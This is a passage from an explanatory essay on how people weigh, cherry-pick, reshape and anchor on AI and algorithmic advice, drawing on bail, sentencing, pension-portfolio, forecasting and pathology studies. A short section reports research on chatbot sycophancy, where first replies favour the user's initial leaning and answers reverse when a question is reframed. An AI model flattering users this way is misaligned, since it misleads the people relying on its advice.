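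The Intercept cites a 2019 study which found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. A statewide gap like this can arise without any judge applying a double standard, even though it looks like the South office. It would appear, for example, if judges in counties with many Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for everyone. In Kentucky, differences between judges seem to explain most of the gap. It harms Black defendants just as much either way, but it is weaker evidence that individual judges accept or reject advice according to race.

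Judges in Virginia have taken age into account when deciding whether to follow a risk score's sentencing recommendations. The state introduced the score in the early 2000s to keep low-scoring nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that offenders who just qualified for a recommendation against prison were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and got sentences about 23% shorter. Yet judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

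Young offenders tend to have high scores, because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending. Full compliance with the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. It would also have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. The actual rise was 4 points, because judges often spared the young despite their scores. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. The score measures only the risk of reoffending, so a judge could accept it as perfectly accurate and still override it. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the overrides as a sign that judges had other objectives.

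Race is harder to explain in this way. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. No principle of sentencing justifies that difference in leniency, although the court records may not include everything the judges knew about each case.

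### Choosing an advisor, and asking again

People can also be selective earlier, by choosing whom to ask. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. In one example, a person who cares most about family asks whether to turn down a promotion to spend more time with the children. The first advisor recommends family time because being there is how a parent cares for a child. The second also recommends it, but because declining this promotion leaves room for a better offer later. The third recommends the promotion because the money will help support the family.

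Participants then said which advisor they would ask about a similar decision. In 40% of cases, they chose the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose the advisor that agreed with them on both 31% of the time, and the one that agreed only on the decision 29% of the time. If people mainly wanted to hear that they were right, the advisor that recommended the opposite decision should have been chosen least often.

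However, Park and colleagues inferred the "opposite" decision from the questionnaire and didn't ask participants what they themselves would do. A parent who values family may have wanted the promotion all along, in which case the third advisor gave them a good excuse to take it rather than challenging their view. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

Participants' preferences shifted when they considered using the same advisors for new tasks, such as replying to a friend or screening job applicants. The advisor that agreed with them on both counts gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the third advisor, though no advisor had a clear lead. Participants wanted no advisor in 12% of choices when the AI would only advise, and in 38% when it would act for them. People may welcome an opposing view as long as they can ignore it. But participants chose advisors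 for the new tasks without seeing their advice, so the shift may also reflect this lack of information.

A person who doesn't like a chatbot's answer can ask again, reword the question or try another chatbot. Direct evidence seems to be lacking on how often people do this until they get an answer they agree with. They may not often need to, since in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a chatbot's first reply contained more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it in 24 of 30 decision tasks, and more against it in only 2.

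*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who posed as somebody else, compared versions of ChatGPT, and noticed that its answer could reverse when they reframed the question. They were trying to catch the chatbot flattering them, but the same methods would work for someone looking for a welcome answer. It is also unclear whether agreement keeps people coming back. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) draws on a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that affirmed them, contradicted them, or was balanced and did neither. People brought subjective personal questions to the affirming and contradicting chatbots at nearly the same rate (5.4% and 5.5%), and slightly less often to the balanced one (4.4%).

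Asking until the answer is yes destroys most of the answer's value as evidence. Suppose a chatbot approves 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, and that each new attempt produces an independent answer. If a plan is as likely to be good as bad, a single approval raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 73%. Now suppose the user asks up to five times and stops at the first yes. A good plan is almost certain to get one, but a bad plan has a chance of

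1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

and an approval then raises the chance that the plan is good to only 55%. A user who kept count would do better, because a yes that comes only after four refusals is strong evidence that the plan is bad. In practice, a chatbot's answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so repeated attempts tell the user less than this calculation assumes.

### Why trusting agreeable advice can be rational

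The main objection to treating selective adoption as an error is a good one. What we already know is evidence about whether an advisor is reliable, so it can be rational to trust advice more when it agrees with us. For example, anyone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 will doubt a calculator that shows 54, and it would be odd to call that bias.

Suppose an official has visited a restaurant and is 80% sure that its kitchen is dirty. The official knows little about the office's AI system and considers two possibilities equally likely: that the system is good, and right 90% of the time whether kitchens are clean or dirty, or that it is useless, and right 50% of the time. If the kitchen is dirty, the chance that the system says so is

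0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

and if the kitchen is clean, the chance that the system wrongly calls it dirty is 0.3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the first two rows of this table. The other two rows show common ways of getting it wrong.

| | System says "dirty" | System says "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is good (50% before) | 60% | 34% |
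| Chance that the kitchen is dirty (80% before) | 90% | 63% |
| The same, if the official ignores unwelcome advice | 90% | 80% |
| The same, if the official counts the prior view twice | 92% | 70% |

The official is right to think better of the system when it agrees and worse of it when it disagrees. Suppose the official also closes any restaurant that is more likely dirty than not. The restaurant then closes whether the probability that it is dirty is 90% or 63%. In cases like this, a perfectly rational official would follow every recommendation that matched their own view and none that didn't, and would look even more selective than the officials in the South office. Acceptance rates alone therefore can't show that somebody is biased.

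But the official's confidence still has to fall when the system disagrees. The official starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the kitchen is dirty. A "dirty" verdict multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and a "clean" verdict divides them by the same number. That number already accounts for the official's doubts about the system, and would be 9 if the official were certain that the system was good. Those doubts are a reason to adjust less after either verdict, rather than to adjust only when the system agrees.

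The last row of the table shows a subtler mistake. The official hears "clean", concludes that the system is probably useless, and then uses that lower opinion to decide how seriously to take the same verdict. The official has now used the prior view twice, once as evidence against the system and again as evidence that the kitchen is dirty. The mistake may be hard to notice because each step seems reasonable by itself.

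Bayes' rule also takes the starting belief as given, so it can show whether people are consistent but not whether that belief is true. A school-board member with the prejudice that Moroccan-Dutch teachers perform worse will find a low score for El Amrani more credible, and will have applied the rule correctly.

### How to recognise cherry-picking

Researchers could test whether officials apply the same standard of proof to welcome and unwelcome advice by giving them identical evidence of a system's accuracy, varying only what it recommends, and measuring how closely they check its reasoning. Some extra checking of surprising advice is sensible, but an official who checks only unwelcome recommendations will miss errors that favor their own view. Asking officials to write down in advance what would change their minds would make it harder for them to shift that standard later.

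Average confidence over many cases can also reveal selective adoption. Before the AI system gives its verdict, the official in the example should expect it to say "dirty" 62% of the time. The official's average confidence after advice should therefore be 0.62 × 90% + 0.38 × 63%, or about 80%, the same as before the advice. This is because someone who could predict that advice would make them more confident should already be more confident. An official who ignores unwelcome advice ends at about 86% on average. If a group's confidence in its first opinions reliably rises after advice, whatever the quality of those opinions, its members are probably counting agreement and discarding disagreement.

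Changing an irrelevant trait, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did with the teacher's name, gives more direct evidence, because no prior knowledge can justify treating the advice differently based on that trait. But people may disagree about which traits are relevant, as they do about age in sentencing.

When researchers can observe outcomes, they can also check whether overrides improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did this with 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Unlike the judges in Virginia, these judges could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime. They overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

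That imbalance might only mean that judges prefer to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. To separate preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared two rates for each judge:

effect of discretion = (misconduct rate among the defendants the judge releases) − (misconduct rate if the court released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores)

If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them get into trouble, but only 12 would have if the judge had released the 80 with the lowest scores, the judge's discretion has caused two extra failures. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done, but the researchers could estimate it because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and their results indicate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have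 behaved.

On average, discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, seemingly by using relevant information that it lacked. In a survey, these judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

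Poor overrides don't prove cherry-picking, since a judge can guess badly without favouring any conclusion. But most of these judges could not defend their overrides by claiming to know something the algorithm didn't. A court could not have found the exceptions by counting overrides, because the accurate and inaccurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. The defendants for whom they overrode it also had similar recorded characteristics.

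## Reshaping: partial use and rewriting of AI recommendations

Reshaping means using part of a recommendation, or changing its content or stated reasons, before acting on it. Suppose the AI system in the licensing office proposes that a restaurant close for 60 days, retrain its staff and pay for a second inspection, because similar restaurants usually fail again. An official who had 20 days in mind might compromise on a 40-day closure. Another might order the training and the inspection but no closure. A third might order everything the system proposed but give the mouse droppings in the storeroom as the reason, which can also hide where the proposal came from.

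None of these officials has to trust the system. An office that counted only exact matches would record the first two as having rejected the system's advice and the third as having accepted it. The weight of advice, here 0.5, applies only to the 40-day closure. A researcher has to compare the order with the proposal item by item to detect a dropped component.

### Pension savers and two AI portfolios

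*Do People Follow AI Advice?*, by Hongseok Choi and colleagues, provides the best evidence on partial use. It reports a 2024 experiment in South Korea with 400 employees aged 35 to 55 who chose the investments in their own workplace pensions and bore the risk. Participants used a table of past returns and risk to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. They then saw an AI-generated portfolio next to their own and could revise their choice. A bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20) depended on a simulation of the final portfolio, so both return and risk affected what they earned.

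Choi and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of two portfolios generated from the same table. GPT-4 Turbo's aggressive portfolio put 60% of the money into high-risk products, and GPT-4o's conservative one put in 20%. Participants knew only that the advice came from an AI system.

About 81% of participants revised their portfolios. Of those who did, 95% moved toward the recommendation they had received, and on average they made about half of the suggested change. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations passed through to the final portfolios (95% confidence interval 30–43%).

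The 95% figure probably exaggerates the AI's influence, because the experiment had no group that revised without advice. The two recommendations called for broadly similar changes to most people's starting portfolios, so anyone who spread their money more evenly on second thought could have seemed to follow either one. The 37% figure doesn't have this problem, because such second thoughts should have been equally common in both groups. Participants' changes also tracked the portfolio they had seen and were almost unrelated to the one they hadn't.

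People who revised their choices also made changes of their own. By the researchers' measure, close to half of the average revision went in directions the AI had not suggested. People may also have adopted some parts of the recommendation and dropped others, since they made about a third of the recommended change in high-risk products but hardly any of the recommended change in how much to put into a single product.

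That could be a deliberate choice to avoid concentration, but it could also be a result of arithmetic. If a participant with 40% in one product moves halfway toward a portfolio with 20% in that product and 30% in another, the participant's largest holding falls to 30%, although halfway between the two portfolios' largest holdings would be 35%. Mixing two portfolios dilutes both, so people can lose a recommendation's concentration without meaning to.

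Half of the participants also read a short explanation of the recommended portfolio. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). People evidently don't need a system's reasons to use its proposal, and are free to supply their own. But the researchers recorded portfolios rather than justifications, so the experiment can't show how often people do this.

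Choi and colleagues also did not select people who distrusted AI. Afterwards, they asked participants about their attitudes to AI, which they used as a control, and how they thought their original portfolio compared with the AI's. About 27% believed that theirs offered both a higher return and a lower risk, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who wrongly believed this changed their portfolios about as much as everyone else, but moved only 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. People who think little of a recommendation may therefore respond by making different changes. Participants may instead have ignored the advice first and then rated their own portfolio highly to justify doing so.

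Both AI models are now more than two years old. A current one might recommend better portfolios, and one that could answer questions might persuade people to move further, so the 37% figure might not hold for other models. But random assignment matters more than the models' age for judging whether the advice changed people's choices. If participants had consulted the newest chatbot themselves, cautious savers would probably have asked for cautious portfolios, and a match between advice and choice would have been weak evidence that the advice had influenced the choice. The experiment instead assigned the portfolios at random, so the content of the advice must have caused the difference between the groups.

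The advice changed how much risk participants took, and those who received the aggressive portfolio took more. It had no detectable effect on how much return participants could expect for the risk they took.

### Calculating pass-through

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an AI system tells one group to put 70% of its savings into risky products and another to put in 20%. The groups end up with 58.5% and 40% on average. Then:

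pass-through = (58.5 − 40) / (70 − 20) = 18.5 / 50 = 37%

If both groups had started at 50%, the first would have moved 8.5 of the 20 points towards its recommendation (42.5%), and the second would have moved 10 of the 30 points (33%). Pass-through combines the two percentages, with more weight on the second group because its recommendation was further away.

The measure does not capture any effect that both recommendations share. If seeing any AI portfolio made everyone bolder and raised both groups by five points, to 63.5% and 45%, pass-through would still be 37%. That increase would show up only in a comparison with people who received no advice.

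In the real experiment, the recommended high-risk shares were 60% and 20%, and the final shares differed by 13.7 points, which gives 34%. The headline figure of 37% covers all eleven products at once. To get it, the researchers placed every portfolio *p* on a line that runs from the conservative recommendation *C*, at 0, to the aggressive recommendation *A*, at 1:

position of *p* = (*A* − *C*) · (*p* − *C*) / |*A* − *C*|²

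The dot means multiplying the two differences product by product and adding the results. A portfolio halfway between the recommendations is at 0.5. One with all its money in the safest product is at −0.44, because even the conservative recommendation is riskier than that. Pass-through is the difference between the two groups' average final positions, adjusted for their starting positions.

### The right to change an algorithm's answer

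The pension savers could change whatever they liked, and that freedom may itself make people more willing to use an algorithm. The classic evidence comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018). Participants made 20 forecasts, for example of students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test, and earned more for accuracy. They first chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. Some could only use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust each one by a limited amount.

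*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a machine-learning model that predicted bicycle rentals. The last row of the table gives the result.

| Forecasting task | Permitted change | Chose the model if they could not change it | Chose the model if they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' test percentiles | Up to 10 percentiles | 32% | 76% |
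| US states' ranks by airline passengers | Up to 5 ranks | 47% | 75% |
| Students' test percentiles, new participants | Up to 2 percentiles | 47% | 68% |
| Hourly bicycle rentals | Up to 50 bicycles | 51% | 74% |

The size of the permitted change hardly affected whether people chose the model. In the third experiment, 71% chose it when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% did when they could adjust them by only 2. People also changed the forecasts less than the rules allowed. Those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved them by 1.33 on average. A person who distrusts an algorithm may thus accept nearly all of its output if allowed to adjust it slightly.

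Letting people adjust a model's predictions can reduce their average error. In the bicycle experiment, the model was off by about 80 bicycles on average. The average error was 128 among participants who could not change its predictions and 110 among those who could adjust them by up to 50. If those who used the unaltered model were off by 80, those who refused it must have been off by about 179 to produce an average of 128. If refusers in the other group were equally inaccurate, the people who adjusted the model were off by about 85. By this rough estimate, their changes made the predictions slightly worse, but still far better than the guesses they would have made alone.

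Letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations to encourage its use is less worthwhile when the alternative is already good. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants chose between estimates from a statistical model and those from another person who was equally accurate. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were least likely to intervene when a recommendation was badly wrong, and when they did, they tended to change it by less. Because the two sources were equally accurate, using the model more often did not make up for the accuracy lost through adjustments.

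### Which of managers' adjustments help

For decades, companies have let planners edit computer forecasts of demand and have kept records of the results. These records are only indirect evidence about distrusted AI advisors, because most concern conventional statistical forecasts and planners may edit a forecast without distrusting it.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of them, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), which seems to draw on the same data, reports that planners adjusted 75% of the forecasts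 and were too confident that this would improve them.

A likely reason for the difference in size is that a planner who cuts a forecast by half usually knows something specific, such as that a big customer has left, whereas one who trims it by 3% may just be tinkering. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) suggests that people may also make needless changes to appear skilled. In its mathematical model, an employer can't directly observe a worker's skill. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, any override would prove skill, so less skilled workers would start overriding it too, even when it was more accurate than they were. A planner who never changed a forecast might also struggle to justify their salary.

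Later data broadly confirm the pattern. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones typically helped, particularly when large. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

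But companies care about more than accuracy. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. Letting merchants override the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone. This is strong evidence that human changes can be worthwhile. The merchants changed an input and the algorithm still calculated the stock, which may have limited the damage from their mistakes.

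Researchers disagree about when planners should change AI forecasts. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found that human changes to machine-learning forecasts in retail helped most when the forecasts were long-range and uncertainty was low. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports that overrides helped when uncertainty was high or historical data were scarce, and did harm when managers were under pressure from stakeholders. The word "uncertainty" may have a different meaning in each paper. If sales vary at random, nobody can predict them and an override adds only noise. But if a new competitor has just opened nearby, a manager may know how it will affect sales before the data show it.

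Disappointment with AI can also change how much people edit. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Managers made larger corrections after poor performance when the forecasts came from AI, apparently because they had expected more of it. They made smaller corrections as the system improved. The retailer changed both the technology and its name, so the laboratory experiments are better evidence that the label "AI" matters. Larger corrections are not necessarily worse, since a system that performs poorly may need them.

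### When reshaping is good judgement

The best reason to change a recommendation is that the decision maker knows something relevant that the system doesn't. For example, an official may know that a restaurant replaced its kitchen yesterday, while the system's data end last month. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the few bail judges who beat the algorithm also seem to have used information it lacked.

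It is not enough for the official to be well informed, because the system may already have the same information. If both rely on the same inspection report, their errors will tend to coincide. The formula for the best weight on advice, given earlier for independent errors, then becomes:

best weight on the system = (*h*² − *rha*) / (*h*² + *a*² − 2*rha*)

Here *h* is the official's typical error, *a* is the system's, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the official's typical error is 1.5 times the system's. If their errors are independent (*r* = 0), the system should get a weight of 0.69, which leaves 0.31 for the official's own estimate. With a correlation of 0.6, the system should get 0.93. With a correlation of about 0.67, the system should get all the weight, so the official would do best to accept the recommendation unchanged. A less accurate official whose errors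 were unrelated to the system's could contribute more than an official whose errors were this closely correlated with them.

People seem to overlook the overlap between an AI's information and their own. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and others, who found that radiologists gave an AI system's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for this overlap. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would be best to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds the same idea into a general model, in which the benefit of AI advice depends partly on how much it adds to what a person already knows.

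Apparent distrust of AI can also be overconfidence in one's own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people responded too little to AI predictions, and that this was due more to overestimating the precision of their own information than to having too little confidence in the AI. Telling such people how accurate the system is might not help much, since they mainly misjudge their own information.

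Even people who have useful private information tend to use it badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) hypothesize that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and give the algorithm's prediction about the same weight every time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. They call this naïve advice-weighting.

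Suppose the licensing office's system predicts that an inspector will find 10 violations at each of two restaurants. The official has no special knowledge of the first and guesses 14, but has seen the second's new kitchen and guesses 2. The inspector then finds 10 violations at the first and 2 at the second. An official who always averages the system's prediction with their own guess would have predicted 12 and 6. No fixed weight can be right for both restaurants, because the system's prediction was correct for the first and badly out of date for the second.

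Balakrishnan and colleagues confirmed this tendency to average in an online experiment in which participants predicted the demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Averaging increased their prediction errors by 20–61%. In a second experiment, showing people which information the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%, even though its workings remained hidden. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of what they alone knew reduced errors by 34%.

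In the bicycle experiment, Bohlen and colleagues showed some participants how the model worked and found no significant improvement in accuracy or in willingness to use it. This seems to conflict with the benefit of transparency, but those participants had the same information as the model, so learning what it used could not reveal anything it lacked. Transparency may be most useful when it helps people notice information that a system lacks.

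An office could also ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, as *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes, instead of asking for their own forecast. The official would answer zero for the first restaurant and minus eight for the second. This keeps the official's random errors about everything else, such as the guess of 14, out of the result.

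The pension savers also had private information. The AI models had the product table but no details of the savers' families, debts or retirement plans, so partial use of the advice may have been sensible for many savers. This doesn't justify partial use by the quarter or so who wrongly believed their own portfolio was better on both return and risk, because the figures they needed were in the table the AI had used.

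## Anchoring: the pull of advice that has been dismissed

Anchoring occurs when seeing a value shifts someone's judgement toward it by more than the information it provides justifies. An official who reshapes a proposal keeps part of it on purpose, but one affected by anchoring may reject the whole proposal, try to ignore it, and still order a longer closure than if they had never seen it.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, retells the classic demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. In the terms used for the pension experiment:

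pass-through = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 36%

That is almost the same as the 37% among the pension savers who saw AI-generated portfolios. The tasks are too different for the match to mean much, but it shows that a pass-through of this size doesn't prove people found the advice worth following.

### Why a rejected number could still matter

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the number they have seen and move away from it only until they reach a value that seems plausible. Somebody who starts from 65 stops near the top of the plausible range, and somebody who starts from 10 stops near the bottom. If this is right, people who know that a number is bad should move further from it, and more time and effort should weaken the effect.

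Insufficient adjustment explains the effect of the wheel better than the effect of advice. A judge who has already written down an estimate has no obvious reason to start again from the advisor's number. If the judge starts from that estimate and adjusts too little, the judge will underuse the advice, and *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this as one reason why people discount advice. The explanation therefore predicts that useless advice should hardly affect a judge who has a first estimate. It also requires people to adjust in a single direction from an anchor, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that they do.

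The main rival explanation is selective recall. To decide whether a number could be right, people look for reasons it might be, so they mostly remember facts that fit it. An official who wonders whether a restaurant could deserve 180 days thinks of the mouse droppings, the earlier warning and the customer who fell ill. The official then rejects the 180 days but still has those facts in mind when choosing a number. On this account, people who have considered advice seriously enough to reject it get little protection from knowing it is bad.

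A third possibility is that people don't quite believe the advice is useless. They might suspect that nobody would show them a number for no reason. Better information could correct this misjudgment, whereas selective recall could affect even people who judged the advice's quality perfectly.

### Advice that people know is useless

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) tested these ideas in four experiments. The researchers told judges that the advice was useless, and the judges still moved their estimates toward it. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for how far judges had meant to use the advice. The part of the movement that the researchers attributed to anchoring also did not depend on the quality of the advice. Anchoring thus seems to pull judges toward even worthless advice, and an advisor's good reputation seems to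 lead them to use the advice deliberately as well.

Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) summarise these experiments and earlier work by Yaniv and Kleinberger in *Right, No Matter Why*. They report that people moved about 10% of the way towards bad advice, 30% towards average advice, and almost 50% towards advice that judges considered perfect. If the same 10% applied in the licensing office, an official who had 20 days in mind and saw a worthless proposal of 60 would order 24.

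The 10% figure is far below the 32% that *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) found for advisors described as low in quality. The gap makes sense because a novice usually knows something, so giving their advice some weight can be reasonable. For advice that a person has dismissed altogether, 10% is probably the better guide.

A shift this small could partly be an artefact of scoring moves away from the advice as zero, because random changes of mind can then only raise the average. If 5% of judges moved away from the advice by 40% of the distance, scoring them as zero would add two percentage points to the average weight. In ordinary advice experiments, less than 5% of scores fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the artefact is unlikely to explain the whole 10%. However, people may react against useless advice more often than against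 ordinary advice.

Experiments that use random numbers avoid the problem, because participants have no reason to think the numbers carry information about the right answer. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), experienced legal professionals chose sentences after seeing a demand for a particular sentence. Their sentences moved toward the demand when it came from an irrelevant source, when they knew that somebody had picked it at random, and even when they had produced it themselves by throwing dice. Professional experience evidently doesn't remove the effect.

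In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler presented the same information to some people as advice and to others as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still affected their judgements in all four experiments. How far people shifted their judgements was related to their confidence only when the information was presented as advice. This suggests that people who saw an anchor were influenced by it even though they didn't regard it as informative.

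None of this research used an AI advisor. The nearest case is Schultze's *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice", 2010), where judges saw numbers that a computer had supposedly generated at random. The instructions said the numbers had no validity, but the judges still gave them some weight. Schultze traced this partly to selective recall and partly to judges overestimating the numbers' validity, so two of the three explanations may be right at once. We can plausibly infer that people treat a chatbot's rejected answer the same way, since selective recall doesn't depend on who supplied the number.

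### Extreme advice

Even a small weight can produce a large shift if the advice is far enough away. Suppose a person's own estimate is 300. A distrusted AI system says 900, and a trusted advisor says 400:

| Advisor | Advice | Distance | Weight | Shift | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusted AI system | 900 | 600 | 0.1 | 60 | 360 |
| Trusted advisor | 400 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 350 |

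The distrusted system moves the person further, although the trusted advisor gets five times the weight. The system would have less effect than the trusted advisor only if its advice got a weight below 50/600, or about 0.08. Anyone who can predict the weight can exploit it. An advisor who wants a final estimate of 350 and expects a weight of 0.1 can get it by saying 800 (300 + 50/0.1). A system with a misplaced decimal point could have the same effect by accident.

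The example assumes that the weight doesn't fall sharply when the advice becomes extreme. But social judgment theory, an older account of persuasion, predicts that moderately different messages change people's minds most and very different ones change them less. Schultze and colleagues (2015) tested this in experiments with a total of 344 participants, who estimated distances between European capitals, the calories in foods, or the dates of historical events. A computer generated the supposed advisor's answers from each participant's first estimate, so the researchers could control exactly how far the advice was from that estimate.

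In the third experiment, the advice was up to 150% above the first estimate. Some judges believed their advisor had ranked 7th of 100 people on the task, and others believed 78th. Judges gave the poorly ranked advisor about 11 percentage points less weight, and ignored this advisor's more distant answers nearly 40% of the time, against about 20% for the well-ranked advisor. But with both advisors, the absolute shift in the judges' estimates kept growing as the advice got further from the first estimate. For the poorly ranked advisor, the shift was roughly a fifth of the distance, so advice 50% above the first estimate raised the final one by about 10%, and advice 150% above raised it by about 30%.

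In the last experiment, which had 98 participants, each extra step in distance seemed to add less to the shift than the one before, but even the furthest advice moved people at least as much as nearer advice did. Within this range, exaggeration works even for an advisor with a poor reputation.

That range is too narrow to show how people respond to absurd advice. The 900 in the example is 200% above the person's own estimate, and a proposal of 180 days is 800% above 20. The students also knew little about the questions, so an answer 150% above their own may not have seemed ridiculous to them. If people adjust until they reach a plausible value, 900 and 9,000 should both leave them at the edge of the plausible range, and the pull should level off without disappearing. If the pull comes from selective recall, it might weaken, because hardly any facts fit a distance of 9,000 kilometres between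 Paris and Rome. There seems to be a lack of research on how people react to wildly implausible numbers from AI systems, so the 60 in the table is an illustration rather than a forecast.

### Tests with AI advice

In their own experiment, Sergeeva and colleagues asked 300 Americans to rate ten health claims from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), showed them verdicts described as coming from an AI fact-checker, and let them change their ratings. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, some also saw a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT, and some saw an explanation that was vague, irrelevant or in favour of the opposite conclusion. More than half of those who saw only a verdict moved their ratings toward it, and getting a verdict often mattered more than the kind of explanation that came with it.

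A nonsensical explanation is a reason to doubt the system, so the result suggests that visible signs of poor quality don't cancel the system's influence. But the participants weren't told to disregard the verdicts, and they may have thought that a system could reach the right answer and explain it badly, as people often do.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for anchoring among 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. In both rounds, they judged half of the images under time pressure. The AI generally made them more accurate, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

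The researchers then calculated how well the experts' first estimates and the AI's estimates predicted the final ones. The AI had almost as much influence as the experts' first estimates, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as anchoring. Its influence grew under time pressure, but the experts' first estimates still had slightly more.

There is another possible reason for this result. The AI and the expert were looking at the same image, so their answers would tend to agree even if the expert never saw the AI's. Let *T* be how much the true percentage varies between images, and *E* the variance of the errors in each estimate, and suppose that those errors are independent. In a regression of the expert's second estimate on the first estimate and the AI's, each would then get this weight:

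weight = *T* / (2*T* + *E*)

If *T* is four times *E*, both weights are 0.44, even though the AI has had no influence. An expert's personal habits, such as always guessing a little high, would make the first estimate a slightly better predictor than the AI's, which is the pattern Rosbach and colleagues report. An analysis can remove some of this problem by allowing for differences between images. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI, which would have removed more of the problem and shown how many of the 7% were ordinary second thoughts.

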